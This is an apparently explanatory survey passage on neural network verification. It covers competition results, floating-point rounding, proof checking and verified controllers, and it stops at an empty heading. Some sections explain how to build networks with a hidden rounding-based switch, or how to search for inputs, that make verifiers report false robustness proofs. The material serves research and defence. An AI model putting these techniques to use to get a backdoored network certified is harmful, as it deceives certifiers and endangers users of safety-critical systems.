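### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck decided 3,108 problems and gave no wrong verdicts, while α,β-CROWN gave one. It had or tied for the best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. Its largest loss was on the traffic sign benchmark, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

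Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that has competed since 2020. It came eleventh in 2026 with 489.3 points, far behind the verifier they built in two months with an AI coding tool. The comparison is not quite fair, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half of the benchmarks.

Most of Vibecheck's methods were already known, including bound propagation, optimised slopes and an exact solver for small cases. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". Bak has built verifiers for years and is one of VNN-COMP's two general chairs, so he knew which methods to ask for. The contest also gave him public problems and a score for every version of the program. A beginner might have done much worse with the same AI, but an expert no longer needs several years to write a competitive verifier.

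### Whether one verifier is best

α,β-CROWN has won often enough to look like the obvious choice. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, argues that rankings of this kind can mislead, because a total score does not reveal whether two tools solve the same problems or different ones. The contest also lets developers tune their tools for each benchmark, whereas most users would run a tool with its default settings.

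König's study tested eight verifiers from around 2021 and 2022, at their default settings, on 79 image classifiers. It used 100 images per network and set a one-hour limit for each problem. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

No verifier was best on every set of problems. On ReLU networks for handwritten digits, the version of α,β-CROWN in the study solved 2,247 of 2,500 problems, while a rival called BaDNB solved 1,188. On ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved 2,332 and α,β-CROWN 1,828. By König's count, 250 CIFAR-10 problems would go unsolved if BaDNB were missing from the three graphics-processor tools, and seven would if α,β-CROWN were missing.

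Combining tools can therefore help even when the total time stays the same. Among the tools that use ordinary processors, Neurify solved 915 of the CIFAR-10 problems and VeriNet solved 841. Together, running for half an hour each, they solved 963.

These results are a less reliable guide to the current tools. In 2026 α,β-CROWN had or shared the best score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so it comes close to dominating among tuned tools. König's warning still matters for someone with a new network and no expertise in tuning. NeuralSAT, whose developers say it needs no tuning, decided 78 per cent of the 2026 problems and came fourth, although it gave 94 wrong verdicts.

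### Who sets the problems and who pays

At least 13 of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe from 2026 came from people who also entered a tool, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. The tool teams then voted on which benchmarks would count in the regular track. Developers therefore have some influence over which abilities the ranking rewards, although everyone can see the problems and other groups can propose their own.

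Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, is the only company among the named proposers. It supplied three networks that estimate the remaining working life of an aircraft component, and said it wanted to strengthen ties between verification researchers and the aerospace industry. Its 62 problems are now easy enough that seven tools decided all of them.

Public research money supports much of the work. The 2026 organisers list grants from the US Air Force, the defence research agency DARPA, the US National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation. Two companies that sell software tools, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing. In earlier years the organisers relied on gifts. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists a gift from the Lu Jin Family Foundation, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for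 the teams' test runs that year.

The final evaluation in 2026 would have taken about 1,900 machine-hours if all 13 tools had used the full time limit on every problem in both tracks. At the 2022 price, that is less than 6,000 dollars, though test runs cost extra. The organisers nevertheless describe the cost as high, and they released their evaluation software partly so that teams could test on their own servers. If many companies depended on these verifiers, the organisers would probably find sponsors more easily for such a cheap contest, and more of the problems would come from products.

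## Wrong proofs: rounding errors and bugs in the verifiers

In the competition, a property counts as proved if a verifier reports a proof and no other tool produces a counterexample. Nobody checks the proof, because the rules require only a verdict. A bug in the verifier can make that verdict false. Even a verdict that is true of the network as a mathematical function can be false of the program that runs, because computers round their results.

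### Addition that depends on the order

Most verification research treats a neural network as a function of real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that PyTorch and TensorFlow, two standard machine-learning libraries, use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. These have 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits, and the computer rounds to the nearest one after every operation. They include every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next one is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the result of a sum can depend on the order:

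(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The discrepancy is much smaller when the numbers are similar in size. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6.

A neuron adds up many products, but the definition of the network does not specify the order of addition. Nine numbers can be added in more than two million ways. The order depends on the library and the processor, and a graphics processor that splits a sum among parallel units may use a different order on each run. Some libraries also offer faster methods such as the Winograd algorithm, which applies the filters of an image classifier in less time but with larger rounding errors.

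### Rounding errors that break a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that break a verifier's proof through rounding alone. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that poses robustness as an optimisation problem and solves it with the commercial solver Gurobi. They trained two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, and for each took 32 test images around which MIPVerify had proved the network robust.

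They first darkened each image until MIPVerify could still prove robustness but would have failed if the image were darkened by another ten-millionth. They then found the permitted change to that image that left the correct label with the smallest lead. In exact arithmetic the correct label still wins, but by so little that rounding can change the answer. Finally, they made random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that reduced the lead, until the answer changed or they ran out of attempts.

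They repeated the search for five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch.

| Method for the convolutional layers | Digits broken, of 32 | CIFAR-10 images broken, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
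| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In 82 of 320 cases, the search found a misclassified image in a region that MIPVerify had reported to be free of counterexamples.

These starting images were chosen at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the experiment is not evidence that rounding often causes failures by accident. But a proof of robustness is supposed to hold even against someone who deliberately searches for inputs that violate it.

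Looser verifiers have some protection against rounding errors. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds leave a margin that can absorb small errors. That margin doesn't help if the attacker also chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN reported as robust, then found inputs that changed its answer under all five methods.

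Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, for example by proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, does not rule out wrong proofs. Nothing guarantees that the rounding error stays below such a margin, they note, and a network's designer can enlarge that error.

### Networks built to fool a verifier

An attacker who supplies the network can do far more damage. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, imagine a developer who submits a network to an official body for certification. Their network contains a neuron that, for some inputs, computes

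ω − ω + 1,

where ω is at least 2^54, too large for 64-bit arithmetic to register the added 1. The network that runs adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solvers behind MIPVerify rearrange the calculation and get 0. The neuron acts as a switch, so the verifier analyses a network in which the switch never turns on.

The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time. Such huge weights would look suspicious, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers, which lowers a typical weight to about 6.5 or 2.1. With these versions, all three solvers still gave wrong answers in more than 90% of cases for the smallest ω and in every case for larger ones.

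They then hid the switch in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network adds one to its usual answer, so that a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every picture in the collection, and the specification allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, so an attacker can always trigger the switch. The true failure rate was therefore 100 per cent, but MIPVerify reported 4.38 per cent, the same as for the original network.

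Zombori and colleagues also found a defence: changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. The classifier's accuracy stays at 98.11 per cent, but the two large weights no longer cancel. In about half of the altered networks, the switch never turns on. In one network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3 per cent of the test images. The researchers conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible.

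This attack exploits rounding inside the verifier. Bound-propagation tools can prevent such errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval contains the exact value. But the network may not produce the exact value when it runs. Suppose the verifier computes (ω − ω) + 1 without rounding and correctly gets 1. A device that adds the 1 to ω first will output 0, which is outside the proved range. With 16-bit numbers, an ω of 2,048 is large enough. A designer can connect this neuron to a switch so that the network behaves as proved on one device and flips its answers on another, even though the verifier has no bug and made no rounding error.

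### Making proofs cover rounding

To rule out wrong proofs caused by rounding, a verifier has to bound what the device computes for every order of operations and precision it might use. One approach is to add the largest possible rounding error to the bounds at each step. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't extend that claim to the graphics processors it uses for larger networks. Jia and Rinard note that switching a network to the Winograd algorithm or to less precise numbers would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis, and they ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

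Another approach is to change the network so that rounding errors can be removed. Suppose every product of a weight and an input is a multiple of 0.01, and floating-point error never shifts a sum by more than 0.004. Rounding the sum to the nearest hundredth then recovers the exact value, regardless of the device or the order of addition. This requires coarse weights and activations, and there has been less research on robustly training and verifying such networks.

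A third option is to use tools for ordinary software to verify the code that runs the network, which is usually written in C. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes only a few studies of this kind. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines the rounding problem for another family of certificates, which rely on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

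### Counterexamples that attacks miss

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the competition's vision transformer benchmark, as ACT did in 2026. No other tool had found a counterexample, but Marabou's result turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. For each one, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to misclassify it by only a small margin, since a large margin would have made the counterexample easier to find. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network classify the surrounding points correctly. Each new round of training tended to undo earlier ones, so they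 trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together.

The researchers kept only the counterexamples that much stronger attacks, including AutoAttack and a search with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. In two networks they examined, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly classified point, while the permitted changes to the input were 0.2 and 0.5.

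Any proof reported for one of these 206 problems is false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported ten false proofs when splitting on neurons, and the 2023 version of Marabou reported 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, but neither supported the transformer networks.

The mistakes by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause, a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute bounds. Some image networks contain a layer that averages the values in a small window, which moves along by a fixed step. The library always treated the step as equal to the window's width, and it returned wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Verifiers that share code can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remained unknown.

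SoundnessBench has been part of the competition since 2025. Kaulen and colleagues wrote in their report on that year's contest that every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, from which developers can infer that "proved" is never the right answer. The original benchmark avoided this by including ordinary problems. The 2026 version has 60 problems, and its description says only that some contain hidden counterexamples.

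Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed SAT ReLU, which tests verifiers with logic puzzles. It turns 100 puzzles into neural networks, using a construction similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Manino knows in advance which 50 puzzles have a solution, so he knows the right answer to each verification problem.

### The 2026 error counts

Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with incorrect answers on the regular track in 2026.

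| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no errors. Ladner and colleagues do not separate false proofs from reported counterexamples that were missing or invalid, so NeuralSAT's 94 errors are not necessarily all false proofs. Agate's author, David Shriver, says that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid and contributed to its poor result. All 254 of Agate's correct answers were proofs, which is consistent with his explanation.

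With the 150-point penalty, answering raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than 15 times out of 16. But the organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a tool can get credit for properties it has not proved, as SobolBox did. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the organisers credited it with 204 proofs. Most of those properties may well be true.

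Even for benchmarks with known answers, the organisers say only that they will explore using those answers for marking in future.

The 2026 rules also changed how the organisers check counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted an input that exceeded the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so a true property could appear false, and two tools could give opposite answers that both counted as correct. The input must now satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU.

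If the reference program's output for a submitted counterexample violates the property, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof keep theirs. The reference program also rounds, so for inputs very close to the limit, the outcome still depends on the choice of program.

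### Proofs that a second program can check

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified Marabou so that a second program could check its proofs. One of their examples is the network

y = ReLU(−2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂)),

with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The task is to prove that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's own case splits, and each branch has to end in a contradiction.

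| Inner ReLU | Outer ReLU | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Either | x₁ − x₂ would have to be at most 0, but it is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
| On | Off | y would be 0, but it has to be at least 0.25 |
| On | On | The outer ReLU's input would have to be at least 0, but it is at most −2 |

In a real network, a contradiction may involve hundreds of equations. A result from linear programming, Farkas' lemma, guarantees that one can multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them up to obtain a single equation that no permitted values can satisfy. Marabou stores those multipliers. For the last row of the table they are −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0, and they give

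−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0,

where b is the input to the outer ReLU. Since x₁ is at least 2, x₂ at most 1 and b at least 0, the left side is at most −2 and cannot be 0. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, so it can be a far simpler program than the verifier.

Marabou may tighten its bounds thousands of times in one run, and storing a reason for each step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues therefore keep one set of multipliers for each current bound and update it as the bound changes.

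They tested the method on properties 1 to 4 of the aircraft networks, for which Marabou reported 113 proofs. The proofs had more than 1.46 million branches in total, and the checker rejected 77 of these branches. A second solver, cvc5, then confirmed that each of the 77 contained a contradiction, taking less than 20 seconds per branch. All 113 verdicts were therefore confirmed, although 16 of the proofs contained an error.

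Recording the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. The full slowdown was probably larger, because the researchers had to switch off parts of Marabou that did not yet support proof recording. The proofs also did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search begins.

Proof size is a serious obstacle for larger networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that storing it can take a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies ways to make proofs smaller. No method can keep them short in every case unless NP equals coNP, which is a major open question.

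In 2025, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, and Matthew Dwyer published a method for generating and checking proofs. Their proof format records which ReLUs are on or off in each branch and is meant to work with different verifiers. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

The checker may also have bugs. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker, written in Imandra, for Marabou's proofs. Imandra is a theorem prover, so developers can also use it to prove that the checker is correct. It can calculate with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the check but slows it down, because exact fractions tend to get longer with every operation.

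### What users still have to trust

A checked proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct but is not itself proved. A verified checker removes the need to trust the verifier's search, but users still have to trust the theorem prover, the computer that runs the checker, and the specification. The specification can be wrong, as property 2 of the aircraft networks was.

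Verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which has no precise mathematical definition, so a verifier and the program that runs the network could interpret the same file differently. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation explained convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in one sentence that did not say how to compute the result. Other entries refer readers to the manuals of particular libraries. A working group has started to write a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

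The program and the processor that run the network also belong to the trusted base. Isac and colleagues' proofs assume exact arithmetic, so even a perfect checker would accept a proof that a neuron computing ω − ω + 1 outputs 1, when rounding could make the device output 0.

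## Neural controllers with proofs of stability and safety

When a network steers a machine, the trusted base also includes the equations that describe how the machine moves. A requirement such as "the aircraft stays on the runway" applies to the closed loop of network and machine, and is the kind of whole-system specification that the 2016 agenda recommended.

### Three kinds of proof

Take a machine whose state is a single number x, its distance from where it should be. Left alone, it drifts away, because each step multiplies x by a = 1.2. A controller adds the command u = −0.7x, so

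x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) = 0.5x(t).

The machine and the controller are both ReLU networks, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

**Reachable sets.** One method computes every state the machine could be in after one step, two steps and so on. With f for the closed loop and R(t) for the set at time t, the conditions are

R(t+1) contains f(x) for every x in R(t), and no R(t) up to time T contains an unsafe state.

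Suppose a controller issues the command −0.7x in state x, and the next state is 1.2x plus the command. If x starts between 1 and 2, it lies between 0.5 and 1 after one step. Verifiers usually compute sets that are too large, and the excess accumulates. Interval arithmetic that bounds 1.2x and −0.7x separately gives a range of −0.2 to 1.7 after one step. The width of the range grows by a factor of 1.9 per step and reaches 613 after ten steps, when the true width is about 0.001. Reachability tools therefore have to track how the command depends on the state. Their proofs usually cover only the steps they compute.

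**Lyapunov functions.** A Lyapunov function V can prove stability for all time. It resembles energy, in that it is zero at the target state x* and falls with every step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use these conditions:

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other state x

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −κV(x(t)), for a fixed κ > 0

In the example, V(x) = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) meets all three with κ = 0.5. V halves at each step, so the machine approaches its target from any starting point. The verifier only has to check one step from every state, without following the machine over time.

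The check is most difficult near the target, where V barely falls. For x between 0 and w, interval bounds prove only that the new V is at most 0.5w and the old V is at least 0, so they cannot rule out a rise, however small w is. Linear bounds are exact if the verifier splits the range at x = 0. Yang and colleagues changed their verifier to favour splits at the target.

**Barrier functions.** A barrier function B proves safety without requiring the machine to settle:

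B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state

B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state

if B(x(t)) ≥ 0, then B(x(t+1)) ≥ 0

Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and values below −2 or above 2 are unsafe. Then B(x) = 2 − |x| is a valid barrier function. It is also valid for the weaker command u = −0.2x, which keeps x constant. With that command, the machine is safe but never reaches its target, so it has no Lyapunov function.

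In continuous time, the last condition concerns the rate at which B changes. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) requires that B not decrease at its boundary:

∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) = 0,

where f is now the machine's own motion and g(x)u the effect of the command. If B is a ReLU network, the verifier can check it one on/off pattern at a time. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies bounds like CROWN's to this problem.

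### What happens if the model is wrong

The stability proof above is correct, but it applies only to a machine with a = 1.2. In general, the loop multiplies x by a − 0.7 at each step. If the true a is 1.5, V still falls, but by 20 per cent per step instead of 50. At 1.7 the machine stops approaching its target, and above 1.7 it drifts away.

An engineer who knows only that a lies between 1.0 and 1.4 can prove stability for the whole range, because V falls by at least 30 per cent per step for every value of a in it. But that range has to come from measurements, and the verifier cannot check it.

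Real motors also have limited power. If the command cannot exceed 0.7 in either direction, the next state for x above 1 is 1.2x − 0.7, which is smaller than x only if x is below 3.5. Beyond that point, the machine drifts away even at full power. The region of attraction, meaning the states from which the machine returns, is therefore everything between −3.5 and 3.5. This region depends on the model, and if a is 1.3, it shrinks to about 2.33 in each direction.

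### Learned Lyapunov functions

For most machines nobody knows a suitable Lyapunov function V in advance, so researchers train a network to represent it. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020; first presented in 2019) paired a learner with a falsifier. The learner adjusts V and the controller to reduce violations of the conditions at sampled states. The falsifier, a solver called dReal, searches the whole region for violations and returns any it finds as new training data. If it finds none, the conditions hold throughout the region except in a tiny ball around the target, which the researchers excluded to avoid numerical problems. The controllers were almost always linear, so usually only V was a neural network.

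Yang and colleagues report that this method struggled with more than two state variables. In 2023, Junlin Wu and colleagues handled four, for a pole balanced on a cart. They also reported a six-variable aircraft, but Yang and colleagues found that the code had checked the wrong region. It skipped every state in which any of the six variables was within 0.1 of zero, which is 47 per cent of the box, when it should have skipped only states in which all six were. After Wu's group corrected the mistake, training for the aircraft no longer succeeded.

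Yang and colleagues made two main changes. They used ordinary adversarial attacks to find counterexamples during training, and ran the expensive verifier, α,β-CROWN, only afterwards. They also relaxed the requirement. Earlier methods made V fall everywhere in a box, then kept only the largest region of the form V(x) < ρ that fitted inside. If that region is a ball, it fills 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions but only 1.6 per cent in eight. The new requirement is that for every state in the box,

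*either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls as required and the next state is still in the box.*

The proved region is then every state in the box with V(x) < ρ, and it can extend into the corners.

Their hardest case was a drone that moves in a vertical plane and senses the ground with six lidar rays. A second network estimates the drone's state from the readings, so the proof covers eight numbers, four for the state and four for the errors in the estimate. Each network has only 16 hidden neurons, and V is a quadratic function. The proof took 8.9 hours and assumed lidar readings without noise.

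Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, used certified training instead. Their method covers the whole region with boxes, not just the areas around individual examples, and during training it splits any box it cannot yet verify. The final verifier starts from these boxes. The next table compares the volume of the proved region and the verification time for the two methods.

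| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Share of box proved by Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 187 in 25 s | 458 in 2.2 s | 79% |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 6.3 in 94 s | 12.2 in 5.3 s | 52% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 1.35 in 2.7 s | 8% |
| Aircraft taking off vertically | 6 | – | 47 in 16 s | 0.9% |
| Drone, full state known | 6 | 3.3 in 1.1 h | 54 in 49 s | 1.0% |
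| Drone with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ in 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The volumes are comparable only within a row, because each system has its own units. In the last row the region's volume grew by a factor of 164, but because the region has eight dimensions, its width in each direction less than doubled. The small percentages exaggerate the problem for the same reason, since a region with 0.1 per cent of the volume can still span about 43 per cent of every range. However, the box itself is small, allowing the drone to start at most 10 centimetres above or below its intended height.

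These methods treat time as a series of steps. For continuous time, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extends α,β-CROWN and reports verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still calls verification the main challenge in training such functions.

### The 2026 competition for closed loops

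ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools for physical systems, has a category for neural controllers. Most of the tools in this category compute reachable sets. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, performed on twelve benchmarks. The organisers do not rank the tools.

| Benchmark | State variables | Result |
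|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | Proved by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | Proved for all three controllers |
| Steering a simple car to a goal | 4 | Proved by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | Proved for some initial descent rates, refuted for others |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved by three tools, refuted by immrax |
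| Double pendulum | 4 | Proved for one controller, refuted for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | Refuted by three tools |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | Proved by CORA in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | Proved for both controllers |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unsolved |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Proved by CORA, but only for a smaller set of starting states |

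Spacecraft docking has simple physics, but it is hard to verify because the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. CORA's reachable set grew too large for a proof, and JuliaReach found one only after halving the range of starting speeds. Balancing a pole on a cart is hard to verify because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so overapproximation error can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA proved this case after shrinking every starting range to 40 per cent of its original width, which left 2.6 per cent of the original volume of starting states.

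The tools reached opposite verdicts on the single pendulum because they modelled its controller differently. The controller is supposed to hold each command for 0.05 seconds, but immrax can only model one that adjusts continuously, so both verdicts can be correct. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the tools assumed a fixed rule for how hard the pilot accelerates, although the original requirement covers every permitted response.

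The way a controller is trained can also greatly affect how long it takes to verify. The robot benchmark has one controller trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that the verdicts hardly changed from the previous year, when five tools attempted the same benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, and they call for larger networks and harder problems.

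### A generated camera for a taxiing aircraft

Many controllers take camera images as input, and specifying which images show a runway is as hard as specifying which show a dog. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by replacing the camera with a second network. The aircraft, a Cessna 208B, taxis at 5 metres per second. Its state is its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. The controller network estimates both from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

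The replacement is an image generator. The researchers trained it against another network, which was trained to distinguish its images from those of a flight simulator. They then trained a simpler network to imitate the generator. The generator takes p, θ and two numbers that account for differences such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Together, the generator and controller form a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

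Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted values of the extra numbers. From these bounds and the equations of motion, they computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. They also proved that an aircraft starting up to 10 degrees off course reaches the area around the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there.

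The proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera might deliver at a given position. The generator can approximate the 10,000 training images but probably cannot reproduce even those exactly. The researchers therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one it could generate. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line, which is reassuring but does not prove that the controller would steer the same way on both images. They also restricted the extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often drew flawed images near the original limits of −1 and 1.

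All the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that they were originally colour images of 200 by 360 pixels. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that the proof assumed a controller that updates exactly once per second.

The controller can do worse outside these conditions. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres from the centreline and 10 degrees off course. After 100 metres, the aircraft had less than a 90 per cent chance of being within 1 metre of the centreline. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) searches for images that cause the controller to steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway, at different times of day and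 under clear or overcast skies. Neither study contradicts the proof, because the generator was not required to produce such images.

Newer work uses generators whose extra inputs have a physical meaning. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a car that must brake before an obstacle. Using an existing generator of grey 32 by 32 images, they proved 6,536 of the 10,000 combinations of distance and speed in their grid safe and found failures in the other 3,464. The previous best method had left 38 per cent of the combinations undecided. Most of the failures are unavoidable, because in nearly a third of the grid even full braking could not stop the car in time. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

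For colour images they trained their own generator, in which the extra numbers represent conditions such as lighting. It has only 29,000 parameters, and it reproduced simulated camera images better than a much larger earlier generator. They settled more than 80 per cent of the grid in 550 hours, but used a simpler distance-estimating network than the original benchmark did. The original network is more than twice as accurate, but in ten hours they could prove only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the simpler one. They state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to a real camera.

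### How many state variables a proof can handle

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. α,β-CROWN checked about 14,000 boxes to finish the proof for the pendulum with a weak motor, and 2.7 billion for the drone with lidar. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that verification may fail altogether if the dimension is too large. They suggest splitting on values inside the network as well as on the state.

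Reachability analysis has handled systems with twelve state variables because its proofs usually cover less than Lyapunov proofs do. The ARCH-COMP quadrotor starts with six of its twelve variables fixed at zero, and the proof covers five seconds. A Lyapunov proof covers every state in its region for all time. Replacing a camera with a generative model reduces the number of inputs, but the system must still have few state variables. The aircraft and the car each have two.

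A robot arm with seven joints already has fourteen state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. For larger machines, engineers would have to prove a property of a simplified model and then justify the simplification separately.

### From the model to a real machine

Most of this research has been done only in simulation. Yang and colleagues tested their controllers on simulated machines, and the ARCH-COMP benchmarks are sets of equations. There is no public record of a neural controller entering regular service because of a stability or reachability proof. Aircraft researchers have instead flown networks without such proofs, with a simpler controller ready to take over.

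The clearest test on hardware involved a small racing car that steers by lidar. In *Case Study* (2019), Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues analysed neural controllers for this car on a square track in a hallway, assuming constant throttle and 90-degree right turns to keep verification manageable.

The researchers also ran the controllers on the real car, which had a number of accidents. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) traces these to noise in the lidar data. Metal and other reflective surfaces deflected some of the rays, so the sensor reported gaps where there were walls. When they covered the reflective surfaces, the car had far fewer accidents.

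## Aircraft certification and the record of use in products

Aviation is a good place to look for proofs that influenced a real decision, because an aircraft maker needs an authority's approval before putting a new system into service. The authority wants evidence that the system has no unintended behavior. For ordinary airborne software, developers trace each part of the code to a requirement and test until every branch of the program has run. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that neither method works for a neural network, because a few tests can run all of its code and no layer or weight corresponds to a requirement.

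A proof about the trained network could fill this gap. A 2011 supplement to the main standard for ordinary aircraft software already lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs.

### An estimator of bearing life

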